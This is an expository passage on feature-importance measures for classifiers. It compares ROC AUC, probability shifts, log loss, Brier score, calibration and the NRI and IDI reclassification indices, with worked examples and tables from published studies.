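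For this reason, *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, calls ROC AUC potentially misleading under severe imbalance, although Janitza and colleagues recommend it for unbalanced data. These positions are compatible because ROC AUC gives rare positives more weight than accuracy does, but each false alarm still has little effect on it when there are thousands of negatives.

In Pinterest's model, shuffling the 189 groups together raised ROC AUC for clickthroughs by 2.0% but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by 3.8%. Going by ROC AUC, the company could delete all of them, but the fall in the precision-recall area implies that the model needed them. Pinterest later used the precision-recall area to choose eight features to delete from this model. After retraining, a three-week test on users found no significant fall in clickthroughs or in the other two kinds of engagement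 reported.

### Why a good model hides a useful feature

The same feature can add much less to ROC AUC when the other features already predict well. The simplest case has scores that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and means that are Δ apart. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's score is then normal with mean Δ and variance 2. ROC AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

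ROC AUC = Φ(Δ/√2)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A supplement to *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) proves a version that allows the classes to have different variances. *ROC curve analysis for functional markers* (2024) gives a formula for the best linear combination of several features. If the features are independent within each class, the formula implies that their squared separations add, so two features with separations Δ₁ and Δ₂ have a joint separation of √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²).

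The table below shows the effect of adding an independent feature to a model. The feature has a separation of 0.5 and a ROC AUC of 0.64 by itself. The last two columns assume equal class sizes, correct predicted probabilities and a threshold of 0.5.

| ROC AUC without the feature | ROC AUC with it | Gain in ROC AUC | Gain in accuracy | Fall in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.736 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
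| 0.80 | 0.819 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| 0.90 | 0.908 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.016 |

In all three rows, a rise of one standard deviation in the feature's value adds 0.5 to the log-odds, yet the gain in ROC AUC is about four and a half times as large in the top row as in the bottom one. Because the squares of the separations add, the feature increases the separation by 0.15 in the top row (from 0.74 to 0.89) but only by 0.07 in the bottom row (from 1.81 to 1.88). The same increase in separation also corrects about half as many pairs in the bottom row, where few pairs are close to a tie.

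The improvement in accuracy shrinks by a factor of about three, so switching to accuracy wouldn't solve the problem. The improvement in log loss shrinks by a factor of less than two. Part of the contrast also comes from how the improvement is expressed. The feature corrects 12% of the misordered pairs in the top row and 8% in the bottom row, which is a much smaller difference.

Removing the feature and refitting the model lowers ROC AUC by the gains shown in the table. Shuffling the feature instead lowers it about twice as much, by roughly 0.07 in the top row and 0.017 in the bottom row, because the fixed model still uses a feature that is now noise. With either method, the drop shrinks from the top row to the bottom row by about the same factor, so drops in ROC AUC are easier to compare between features of one model than between models of different quality.

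Correlation between features can affect the gain from a new feature more than the quality of the base model does. *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (2026) examines how the gain from a second feature varies with the sign and size of its correlation with the first, a correlation that may differ between positive and negative cases. If the correlation is the same in both classes and the first feature has a ROC AUC of 0.70, the formula for the best combination gives a joint ROC AUC of 0.736 for independent features, 0.704 at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.81 at −0.5.

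*Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* describes a paradox in which a statistically significant feature barely raises ROC AUC, especially when the AUC is already high. Researchers therefore looked for other measures, including the integrated discrimination improvement, which uses average predicted probabilities.

Comparing percentage gains can exaggerate the differences between these measures. In an example from *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, a new feature raises ROC AUC from 0.822 to 0.841, or 2.3%, while a rescaled Brier score rises by 12.4%. The Gini index, which equals 2 × ROC AUC − 1 and is unrelated to the Gini importance of a random forest, rises by 6.1% in the same example. It contains the same information as ROC AUC but starts at 0 for a useless model instead of 0.5. Percentage gains on different scales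 are therefore of little use for judging which measure is more sensitive.

A small gain may also mean that the feature adds little. In *Hidden metabolic obesity phenotypes and risk of incident type 2 diabetes*, adding fatty liver to a clinical model raised ROC AUC from 0.898 to 0.905, with a 95% interval for the change of −0.0004 to 0.018. The Brier score hardly changed either, so there was no clear sign that ROC AUC understated the feature's contribution because its starting value was high.

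### Testing whether ROC AUC has changed

Analysts often test whether a new feature's coefficient in a regression differs from zero, then test whether adding the feature improves ROC AUC. Pepe, Kerr and colleagues proved in *Testing for improvement in prediction model performance* (2012) that the two null hypotheses are the same. Conditioning on the new feature as well as the existing ones leaves the ROC AUC of the true probabilities unchanged only if it leaves the probabilities themselves unchanged. Vickers, Cronin and Begg had argued informally for the same conclusion in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (2011).

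The proof relies on the fact that ranking cases by their true probability given X and Y produces an ROC curve at least as high, at every point, as any other use of X and Y. The curve for X alone therefore never rises above the curve for X and Y, so if the areas are equal, the curves must coincide. The two sets of probabilities then have the same distribution and hence the same variance. The difference between those variances equals the average squared difference between the two probabilities for each case, so this average must be zero.

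The theorem requires a model to output the true probabilities given the features it uses. For such models, any feature that changes these probabilities also raises ROC AUC, though the increase may be tiny. The example in which removing a copy of a measurement halves every log-odds and leaves ROC AUC unchanged doesn't contradict the theorem, because setting a feature to zero in a fixed model doesn't produce the true probabilities given the remaining features.

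Although the hypotheses are the same, the tests perform very differently. The DeLong test, the usual choice for ROC AUC, treats the two models as fixed, but the analyst has normally estimated their coefficients from the same data. When the new feature is useless, the two models are also nearly identical, and the difference in their AUCs doesn't follow the normal distribution that the test assumes.

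Pepe and colleagues measured the consequences in 1,000 simulated datasets per setting, using an existing feature with a ROC AUC of 0.70. The table shows how often each test was significant at the 5% level with 100 positives and 900 negatives. When the new feature is useless, a valid test should be significant in 5% of datasets.

| Test | New feature useless | New feature with separation 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
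| Regression coefficient (Wald test) | 5.1% | 90.8% |
| Change in ROC AUC, cutoff set by simulation | 5.0% | 79.9% |
| Change in ROC AUC, bootstrap with refitting | 1.4% | 66.6% |
| Change in ROC AUC, DeLong test | 0.2% | 28.0% |

The DeLong test almost never gave a false alarm, but it missed the real effect in 72% of datasets. With a cutoff that gave the correct rate of false alarms, the change in ROC AUC detected the effect almost three times as often as the DeLong test did. That cutoff came from 50,000 simulated datasets in which the new feature was useless, so it isn't available in practice. The bootstrap, which resamples the data and refits both models each time, recovered only part of the lost power. Pepe and colleagues conclude that faulty testing may explain much of ROC AUC's reputation for insensitivity. However, the regression test performed better than the change in ROC AUC even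 when the latter used the ideal cutoff.

They found the same pattern in data on 284 patients examined for a narrowed kidney artery. Adding blood creatinine to a clinical score raised ROC AUC from 0.78 to 0.82. The regression test gave P < 0.001 and the DeLong test gave P = 0.014. When they added noise to the creatinine values, the regression test still detected the feature (P = 0.009), but the DeLong test didn't (P = 0.12).

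Pepe and colleagues recommend testing the coefficient once, in a well-calibrated model, and then estimating the size of the improvement with a confidence interval. A coefficient test isn't reliable if the regression has the wrong form, and many machine learning models have no single coefficient to test. In those cases they consider it reasonable to compare the models' ROC AUC if the analyst fits both models on one set of data and compares them on another.

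## Measuring the change in predicted probability

A removal changes ROC AUC only if it changes the order of the cases' scores. A more direct approach is to compare the probability p that a case receives with the feature and the probability q that it receives without it. Shen, Ong and colleagues (2008), in *Feature Selection via Sensitivity Analysis of SVM Probabilistic Outputs*, proposed this as a way to choose features for support vector machines, which are classifiers that need an extra step to produce probabilities. Their score is the average size of the shift over n cases:

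mean absolute shift = (1/n) · Σ |p − q|

Arnosti and Danyluk objected that this counts a shift in the wrong direction as much as one in the right direction. They give each shift a sign, s, which is +1 if the case is positive and −1 if it is negative:

signed shift = (1/n) · Σ s · (p − q)

Explanations of single predictions often use the fall in the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. With several classes, the total variation distance, ½ · Σ |pₖ − qₖ|, summed over the classes, can be used instead to compare all the probabilities at once. With two classes, it equals the absolute shift in either class's probability. The last option is the rise in log loss or the Brier score.

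The table shows all of these for the hospital patient whose predicted probability of a return falls from 0.69 to 0.57 when age is removed.

| Score | If the patient returns | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute shift | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Total variation distance | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Fall in the predicted class's probability | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Signed shift | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Rise in Brier score | 0.085 | −0.146 |
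| Rise in log loss | 0.183 | −0.317 |

The first three scores don't depend on what happens to the patient, but they differ from one another in other cases. If removing a feature raised the probability from 0.69 to 0.80, the absolute shift would be 0.11, but the fall in the predicted class's probability would be −0.11. Because positive and negative falls can cancel out, their average over a dataset can be zero even for a feature that changes every predicted probability.

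### How the shift limits the gain in accuracy

The theory is simplest if p is the true probability given all the features and q is the true probability given all but one. Then q is the average of p over the values that the omitted feature takes among cases that have the same values for the other features.

Arnosti and Danyluk's first result is that the mean absolute shift is an upper bound on the accuracy a feature adds to the best possible classifier. That classifier picks the more likely class, so it is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), which equals ½ + |p − ½|. For each case, having the feature improves this probability by |p − ½| − |q − ½|. The improvement can't exceed |p − q|, because moving a number changes its distance from ½ by at most the amount it moved. Averaging over cases gives the bound.

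The bound can be exact or very loose. Suppose a feature raises the probability by 0.15 for half of a group of similar patients and lowers it by 0.15 for the other half. If the group's average is 0.50, the probabilities become 0.65 and 0.35, and the best classifier's accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.65, a gain equal to the mean absolute shift. If the average is 0.75, the probabilities become 0.90 and 0.60. Both are above 0.50, so the feature adds nothing to accuracy.

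A fitted model gives only estimates of p and q, so the bound can fail. Suppose a model predicts 0.51 for each of 100 positive cases with a feature and 0.49 without it. The mean absolute shift is only 0.02, but accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 falls from 1 to 0.

### Absolute deviations and variances

Since q is the average of p within a group of cases that share the same values for the other features, |p − q| is the distance between p and the group's mean. The mean absolute shift is therefore an expected mean absolute deviation. It measures how far the true probability typically is from its average when the feature varies and the others stay fixed.

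The signed shift turns out to be a variance. A case with true probability p is positive with chance p and contributes p − q, and otherwise contributes −(p − q). Its expected contribution is (2p − 1)(p − q), or 2p(p − q) − (p − q). The second part averages to zero within each group because q is the mean of p. The first part averages to twice the mean of p² minus twice q², which is twice the variance of p. Arnosti and Danyluk conclude that

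signed shift = 2 · E[variance of p given the other features]

With true probabilities, removing a feature raises the expected Brier score by half the signed shift, so the two measures rank features identically. When the true probability is p, a forecast of q has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (p − q)². Removing the feature changes the forecast from p to q and so adds (p − q)², whose average is the variance.

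These facts connect the scores in a chain of inequalities:

0 ≤ signed shift, accuracy gain ≤ mean absolute shift ≤ √(signed shift / 2) ≤ ½

The signed shift can't exceed the mean absolute shift because it multiplies each shift by 2p − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. The next step holds because an average distance is never larger than the root of the average squared distance. The last step holds because a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼. Arnosti and Danyluk also trained support vector machines on 143 settings of a simulated feature and found that the mean absolute shift was close to √(signed shift / 2).

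The scores can still rank features differently, as they do in Arnosti and Danyluk's two-feature example. Squaring gives extra weight to large shifts, so the signed shift ranks a feature higher if it changes the predicted probability a lot for a few cases, while the mean absolute shift ranks a feature higher if it changes the probability moderately for many.

How one shuffles a feature also affects the size of the result. If the features are independent, averaging a case's predictions over many shuffles gives q, and the Brier score rises by the variance of p. Scoring each shuffled prediction separately and averaging the scores doubles this rise, because the shuffled predictions vary around q as much as the original ones do.

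### Log loss and information

For one case, the rise in log loss is log(p/q), where p and q are now the probabilities of the class that actually occurred. With true probabilities, the average log loss of a model equals the entropy of the class given the features, a measure of the uncertainty that remains once they are known. Removing feature j raises the average log loss by

H(Y | other features) − H(Y | all features) = I(Y; Xⱼ | other features)

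The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between the feature and the class, which measures how much information the feature adds about the class when the other features are already known.

Covert and colleagues derive this kind of result for any set of removed features, under two assumptions. The model must output the true probabilities, and the analyst must remove features by averaging the model's predictions over the values those features are likely to take given the remaining ones. They acknowledge that the first assumption rarely holds exactly, but training pushes models towards it. Ordinary shuffling meets the second only if the features are independent. Otherwise it can create combinations that never occur in the data, such as a newborn with a driving licence. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) points out that a model that minimises loss on real data may not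 do so on such inputs, so the paper's analysis of shuffling needs an additional assumption.

The next table extends the example of a feature that moves the probability by 0.15 up or down, with equal chance.

| Probability without the feature | With it | Accuracy gain | Mean absolute shift | Signed shift | Rise in Brier score | Rise in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.35 or 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.0225 | 0.046 |
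| 0.75 | 0.60 or 0.90 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.0225 | 0.063 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 or 1.00 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.0225 | 0.117 |

Of these four measures, only log loss grows towards the bottom of the table, where the feature makes some patients' outcomes certain. It suits someone who thinks a step from 0.85 to 1 matters more than a step from 0.50 to 0.65, while any of the other three suits someone who thinks the two steps matter equally.

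The information a feature adds also limits how much it can raise accuracy. By Pinsker's inequality, the mean absolute shift is at most √(rise in log loss / 2), so the accuracy gain is too. In the top row the limit is 0.151 and the gain is 0.15. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) relies on such bounds when it uses mutual information as a stand-in for the achievable accuracy with two equally common classes. The substitution works much less well for a feature added to a model that is already confident, as in the bottom row, where the limit is 0.24 and the gain is zero.

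*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) proves that removing a feature leaves the best achievable log loss unchanged, a score of zero, exactly when the feature is independent of the class given the other features. The family of models must be rich enough to contain the true probabilities. The result holds for any strictly proper scoring rule (one that only the true probabilities optimise), including the Brier score, but not for accuracy, as the two lower rows of the table show.

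A feature can score zero here even if it is informative by itself, like either copy of the temperature column in the bike-rental model. Scoring each feature alone fixes this but fails on another example from Raskutti and colleagues, in which the class is 1 when exactly one of two random binary features is 1. Neither feature is informative by itself, even though the two together determine the class.

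SAGE, a method introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), handles both cases by averaging a feature's contribution over different sets of other features. With log loss and a model that outputs the true probabilities, its scores are weighted averages of conditional mutual information. If two identical features determine a balanced class, the first one added contributes log 2 = 0.69 and the second contributes nothing, so each gets 0.35. In the other example, the first contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.69, so each also gets 0.35. Ewald and colleagues prove that under these conditions a feature scores zero only if it is independent of the class given every subset of the other features. However, the same score can occur in opposite situations, since dropping one of the identical features loses no information about the class,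 while dropping either feature in the other example loses all of it.

### Does the model use the feature, and does using it help?

With true probabilities, a feature that moves the predictions must also be informative. That isn't guaranteed for a fitted model.

Suppose every patient in a group has a 0.7 chance of returning, but the model predicts 0.85 for those with an odd record number and 0.55 for those with an even one. Without the record number, the model predicts 0.7 for everyone. The mean absolute shift is 0.15, the same as for the informative feature in the table above. However, the Brier score improves by 0.0225 and log loss by 0.060, because the record number was moving predictions away from the true probability. All the labels stay the same at a threshold of 0.5, so accuracy does not detect that the model relied on the record number or that this made its predictions worse.

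The mean absolute shift shows whether the model uses the feature, and the change in log loss or the Brier score shows whether using it helps. Raskutti and colleagues make the same distinction. They define a feature as functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever the data look like, and as irrelevant to risk if the best achievable loss is the same without it. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses an applicant's sex needs the mean absolute shift, while a company deciding whether to keep paying for a data source needs the change in log loss or the Brier score.

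Testing a fixed model can't show the value of a feature that the model ignores. Removing the feature doesn't change the model's predictions or loss, even if a different model could use it to predict much better.

Log loss can also measure reliance if the model's full prediction is treated as the truth. Covert and colleagues show that the average rise in loss when a feature is removed then equals the information the feature provides about the model's output, even if the model is inaccurate. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) likewise notes that a loss calculated against the output measures influence rather than performance. Removing the record number raises this loss by 0.055 but lowers the loss calculated from the patients' real outcomes by 0.060.

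The signed shift uses true labels but doesn't reliably measure how useful a feature is. It is zero for the record number, a harmful feature, because the helpful and harmful shifts cancel. It can even be positive for a harmful feature. If a feature raises the prediction for a whole group from the correct 0.7 to 0.9, the shift of 0.2 is in the right direction for 70% of patients and the wrong direction for 30%, so the signed shift is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, but the Brier score gets worse by 0.04. Arnosti and Danyluk prove that ranking by the signed shift is the same as ranking by absolute error, the distance between the probability and the outcome. Absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule, and for a group with a 0.7 chance it is lowest for a forecast of 1. The signed shift agrees with the Brier score only for true probabilities.

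### Tests on simulated and real data

Arnosti and Danyluk tested how well the two shift scores work on biased samples. They simulated five independent features, each with the values a, b and c. Only the first feature affected the class. The chance of a positive was 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 depending on that feature's value, and b was twice as common as a or c. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class, on nine sizes of training set, with 500 runs per size. In each run they recorded whether each score ranked the first feature highest.

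With representative samples, the scores performed about equally well. The researchers then changed how often each value of the first feature appeared in training. The rarer b is, the more important the feature appears. The true mean absolute shift is 0.125, but it would be 0.167 in a population with equal shares of the three values and 0.063 in one where b made up three quarters. As expected, both scores found the feature more often when b was rarer and less often when it was more common, with the larger drop for the mean absolute shift.

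The mean absolute shift has an advantage here because it doesn't need labels after training. When Arnosti and Danyluk calculated it over extra unlabelled cases from the original population, it performed nearly as well under either bias as with representative samples. This worked because the bias affected only how common each value was. If the chance of a positive at each value had also been wrong in the training data, the unlabelled cases couldn't have shown the error.

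The second test used 699 tumours, malignant or benign, described by nine features. Arnosti and Danyluk reduced each feature to two values, which raised the classifier's errors only from 23 to 24. They also added three features of pure noise, drew 20 training sets of each size from 10 to 100, and ranked the 12 features by each score. Neither score ever put a noise feature first. With at least 30 examples, the mean absolute shift ranked all three noise features in the bottom four on every run. The signed shift was less consistent, and even with 100 examples it ranked a noise feature as high as fifth in two of the 20 runs.

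One likely reason is that the signed shift depends on each case's outcome as well as its probabilities, and outcomes add chance variation in small samples. In theory, the cancellation should become an advantage when the model has the wrong form, because errors in the probabilities inflate the absolute shift however many cases there are. Arnosti and Danyluk predicted this but did not test it. Their experiments compared the two probability scores only with each other, so they show that both can separate signal from noise, but not whether either does so better than a drop in accuracy.

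Nguyen, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Symptoms of Amotivation and Anhedonia among University Students*, report both a shift in predicted probability and a drop in performance. They used phone location data from 482 students, 96 of whom had strong symptoms of lost motivation or pleasure. Their classifier used the number of places a student visited each day, the distance travelled each day, and which of 12 trials the student had joined. They removed each group of features in turn and measured ROC AUC, which was 0.674 with all three groups included.

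| Removed group | ROC AUC without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | 0.470 | 0.204 |
| Places visited | 0.584 | 0.090 |
| Trial | 0.636 | 0.038 |

They also calculated the mean absolute shift in the predictions, divided by the average distance of the original predictions from their mean. The division doesn't affect how features rank within a model, but it gives the score a natural unit. A score of 1 means that removing the feature moves the predictions as far, on average, as replacing them all with their mean would.

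The two rankings agree, with distance first and trial last. This is weak evidence that the measures are interchangeable. Two random orderings of three items agree one time in six, and the differences in ROC AUC are large enough that most reasonable measures would probably show them. Each test set also had only about 48 students, roughly ten of them with strong symptoms, although the researchers averaged the results over ten random splits.

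### More than two classes

With several classes, an analyst has to decide which probabilities to compare. Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and removing a feature changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The predicted class's probability stays at 0.5, but the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.2.

*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) suggests calculating a feature's importance for every class and weighting the results by the predicted probabilities. When one class has a probability near 1, this is almost the same as measuring importance for that class alone. Covering every class normally multiplies the computation by the number of classes, but many methods need only one pass on a weighted sum of the model's outputs. If importance means a fall in probability, the example gives 0.5 × 0 +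 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, far less than the total variation distance, because a gain for one class offsets a loss for another.

A large fall in one class's probability can also be misleading. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, give the example of the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two birds with similar blue bodies but different wings. The blue body is evidence for both species, so hiding it lowers the probability of a grosbeak without showing how the model tells the two apart. Their relative confidence drop subtracts the fall for the most similar class, d, from the fall for the target class, c:

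relative confidence drop = (fall in the probability of c) − (fall in the probability of d)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 to the grosbeak and 0.30 to the grandala. Hiding the body changes these to 0.30 and 0.15, and hiding the wings changes them to 0.35 and 0.50. The grosbeak's probability falls more when the body is hidden (0.30) than when the wings are hidden (0.25). But the relative drop, which is the fall in the grosbeak's lead over the grandala, is 0.15 for the body and 0.45 for the wings. With only two classes, the relative drop is always twice the ordinary fall, so it adds no information.

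Zhang and colleagues used the change in predicted probability to evaluate heatmaps of the image regions behind a prediction. The standard method, Grad-CAM, highlights regions that raise the target class's logit, while their version highlights regions that raise it relative to the logits of similar classes. The table compares the two methods on images of 525 bird species. The relative drop is the proportional fall in predicted probability after hiding the top 5% of pixels. The other measure is the area under a perturbation curve for the target class, where lower is better.

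| Classes compared with the target | Area under the curve | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| None (Grad-CAM) | 0.079 | 0.174 |
| Second most likely | 0.079 | 0.198 |
| Third most likely | 0.080 | 0.178 |
| Fourth most likely | 0.081 | 0.174 |
| Three similar classes together | 0.076 | 0.192 |

The area barely differs between methods, while the relative drop rises by up to 14%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that tracking only the target class misses an improvement. However, they acknowledge that a heatmap contrasting the target with the second most likely class directly optimises the relative drop. The gain disappears when the heatmap contrasts the target with the fourth most likely class instead, so part of the gain comes from matching the heatmap to the measure.

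As an independent check, they measured the share of the highlighted areas that fell inside a box around the object. This share rose from 0.58 to 0.63 on a second set of bird images, but only from 0.561 to 0.565 on car images. The check also can't show whether a heatmap highlights a bird's wings or its body, since both are inside the box.

The relative drop also leaves out every class except the target and one rival. If hiding a region moves probability from the grosbeak to a third species and leaves the grandala unchanged, the relative drop equals the ordinary fall, even if the third species becomes the new prediction.

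## Probability, log-odds and calibration

How much a given change in log-odds changes the probability depends on where the prediction starts. Suppose removing a feature lowers the log-odds by 2 for each of two patients. The first patient's log-odds fall from 6 to 4, and the predicted probability falls by 0.016, from 0.998 to 0.982. The second patient's log-odds fall from 1 to −1, and the probability falls by 0.462, from 0.731 to 0.269. The feature supplied the same evidence in both cases, but its effect on the probability is about 30 times as large for the second patient.

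### Saturation

The curve that converts log-odds to a probability p has a slope of p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so a small change in log-odds moves the probability about 25 times as far at 0.5 as at 0.99. Because of this flattening, known as saturation, a feature's influence on a confident prediction appears as only a small change in probability, where a threshold would show no change at all.

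For a single prediction with two classes, features rarely rank differently by change in probability than by change in log-odds. Probability always rises with log-odds, so the feature whose removal causes the largest fall on one scale also causes the largest fall on the other. The rankings can differ if removing some features raises the prediction, removing others lowers it, and the analyst ignores the sign of the change. For example, starting from log-odds of 2, removing one feature might subtract 1 and removing another might add 1.5. The second change is larger in log-odds, but the first is larger in probability (0.150 against 0.090).

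The probability and log-odds scales are more likely to rank features differently when changes are averaged over many cases. On the probability scale, a feature scores low if it matters mostly for confident predictions and high if it matters mostly for borderline ones.

Log-odds and probability are both valid scales, but they suit different purposes. For the first patient, the chance of not returning rises from 0.25% to 1.8%, about sevenfold, which could matter a great deal if the rarer outcome were a missed cancer. But a hospital planning its beds needs to know the expected number of returns, which the feature changes by 16 among 1,000 patients like the first and by 462 among 1,000 like the second.

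Log-odds can also exaggerate small changes in probability near 0 or 1. A fall in log-odds from 12 to 8 is twice as large as either patient's, but it lowers the probability only from 0.999994 to 0.9997. A few cases like this can dominate the average change in log-odds. If a model predicts exactly 0 or 1, as a fully grown decision tree often does, the log-odds are infinite and the average is undefined.

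### Overconfidence and temperature

Some models are overconfident, meaning that their predicted probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. A common correction is to divide all the log-odds by a constant called the temperature. The table shows the effect of a temperature of 2 on four changes.

| Log-odds before and after removal | Fall in log-odds | Fall in probability | Fall in probability at temperature 2 |
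|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.072 |
| 1 to −1 | 2 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
| 6 to 2 | 4 | 0.117 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 to −0.5 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.124 |

Dividing by 2 keeps the cases in the same order, so ROC AUC doesn't change. It also leaves positive log-odds positive and negative ones negative, so every label at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same. An overconfident model and a well-calibrated one can therefore have different drops in probability without differing in a single decision. (At other thresholds the labels can change. The second patient's original probability of 0.731 becomes 0.622, which is no longer above 0.7.)

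Changing the temperature can even reverse the ranking of two features by their effect on the probability. Suppose one feature causes the change in the third row of the table and another causes the change in the last row. In the overconfident model, the second feature's effect is twice as large as the first's. At a temperature of 2, the first feature's effect is 1.8 times as large as the second's.

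A temperature of 2 halves every fall in log-odds, so the ranking of features within a model by that measure stays the same. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because a model whose log-odds are all twice as large will seem to rely twice as much on every feature.

Overconfidence can be measured by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the true outcomes from the model's log-odds:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b · (model's log-odds)

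The coefficient b is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. A slope of 0.5 with a = 0 corresponds to a temperature of 2. Logistic recalibration replaces the model's log-odds with the fitted values.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* applies this to ADNEX, a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, ADNEX had a calibration slope of 0.93, so the spread of its predictions was about right. However, its predictions were too low overall, and 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted. Recalibration left ROC AUC at 0.91 and improved every strictly proper score, but it made accuracy and F1 much worse at the recommended 10% threshold.

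The likely reason is that recalibration raised many predictions and pushed more benign tumours over the threshold. Doctors choose a 10% threshold because they consider a missed malignant tumour nine times as bad as an unnecessary major operation, whereas accuracy counts the two errors equally. Removing a feature could have the same effect. If it shifts all the predictions up or down, part of the change in accuracy comes from the shift rather than from the loss of the feature's information.

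### Two indices from heart research

Medical researchers learned how much calibration matters when they adopted two new measures of a feature's value. In the 2000s they were looking for blood markers that would improve predictions of heart disease, but even promising ones barely raised ROC AUC. Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker*, cite a study of women in which two additions to a model raised ROC AUC only from 0.805 to 0.808 but moved about 30% of them to a different risk category.

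They proposed two alternatives. The net reclassification improvement, or NRI (also called the net reclassification index), counts moves between risk categories. People who go on to have the disease (events) should move up when the new marker joins the model, and everyone else (non-events) should move down:

NRI = [P(up | event) − P(down | event)] + [P(down | non-event) − P(up | non-event)]

The NRI is the sum of two differences and can be as high as 2, so it isn't the percentage of people whom the new model classifies better. A later version, the category-free NRI, counts any rise or fall in predicted probability, however small.

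The integrated discrimination improvement, or IDI, uses the size of the changes:

IDI = (average rise in probability among events) − (average rise among non-events)

The IDI is nearly the same as Arnosti and Danyluk's signed shift, with the new marker as the feature. The signed shift weights every case equally, while the IDI weights the two classes equally. When the classes are the same size, the IDI is exactly twice the signed shift.

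Pencina and colleagues tested the measures on 3,264 people, 183 of whom developed coronary heart disease within ten years. They added HDL cholesterol to a model that already contained the standard risk factors, and used risk categories of under 6%, 6–20% and over 20%.

| Measure | Improvement from HDL | P value |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.012 (from 0.762 to 0.774) | 0.092 |
| IDI | 0.009 | 0.008 |
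| NRI | 0.121 | < 0.001 |

Nearly all of the NRI came from the people with heart disease, of whom 29 moved up and 7 moved down. Among the rest, 174 moved down and 173 moved up.

The P value for ROC AUC came from the DeLong test, which often misses real improvements when one model contains all the features of the other. This may be why the new measures appeared to detect an improvement that ROC AUC had missed. HDL's coefficient in the regression was already significant (P < 0.0001), which showed that HDL was informative without the NRI. Pencina and colleagues themselves wanted ROC AUC to remain the first criterion, and warned that the NRI depends on somewhat arbitrary categories and that poor calibration might affect the IDI.

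### Improvement without information

Net reclassification improvement (NRI) and integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) are not proper scoring rules, so a model with the wrong probabilities can score better than one with the right ones. *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* (Hilden and Gerds, 2014) shows in simulations that even the model that generated the data can be altered to score better without any new measurement.

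For example, half of the patients in a group have a true risk of 0.7 and half have a true risk of 0.3. The old model predicts these risks correctly, and the new one exaggerates them to 0.9 and 0.1. The average prediction rises from 0.58 to 0.66 among events and falls from 0.42 to 0.34 among non-events, so the IDI is 0.16. The category-free NRI is 0.8, because 70% of events move up and 70% of non-events move down. ROC AUC stays at 0.70, while the Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25 and log loss from 0.61 to 0.76.

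Overfitting produces the same kind of exaggeration in practice. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) describes an experiment by Hilden and Gerds, who trained two decision trees, one much more prone to overfitting than the other. On new data, the more cautious tree scored better on the Brier score, but the overfitted tree scored better on the NRI.

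Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013), in *Net Reclassification Index*, tested the effect of useless markers in a simulated population of 10,000 people with a baseline risk score, one useful marker and four markers unrelated to the outcome. They fitted logistic regressions to 419 people and evaluated the models on the other 9,581.

| Added to the baseline score | Change in ROC AUC | Category-free NRI | Two-category NRI |
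|---|---|---|---|
| The useful marker | +0.034 | 0.690 | 0.065 |
| Four useless markers | −0.012 | 0.129 | 0.023 |

All six results had P values below 0.001. ROC AUC correctly showed that the useless markers had made the predictions worse, but both versions of the NRI showed an improvement. The researchers then repeated the analysis with 100 random splits. For the useless markers, the category-free NRI was significantly positive in 62% of splits and the two-category NRI in 82%, while the change in ROC AUC was never significantly positive.

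These results are surprising because testing a model on new data normally prevents overfitting from looking like improvement. A larger test set doesn't help, because it reduces the random error but not the bias, so the false improvement becomes more likely to appear statistically significant. *Net risk reclassification p values* reports a similar simulation with test sets of only 420 or 840 people, where the NRI gave false positives 19% to 34% of the time. A likelihood-ratio test had the correct false-positive rate of about 5%.

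### How saturation misleads the NRI

The blog post *Net Reclassification Index* (2015) traces the bias in the category-free NRI to the curved relationship between log-odds and probability. A useless marker gets a coefficient that is not quite zero, so it moves people's log-odds up and down symmetrically. The curve is flatter towards probabilities of 0 and 1, so the resulting changes in probability are lopsided. People at low risk have many small falls and a few large rises, which roughly cancel out, while for people at high risk, small rises outnumber large falls. The category-free NRI counts only the direction of each change and ignores its size.

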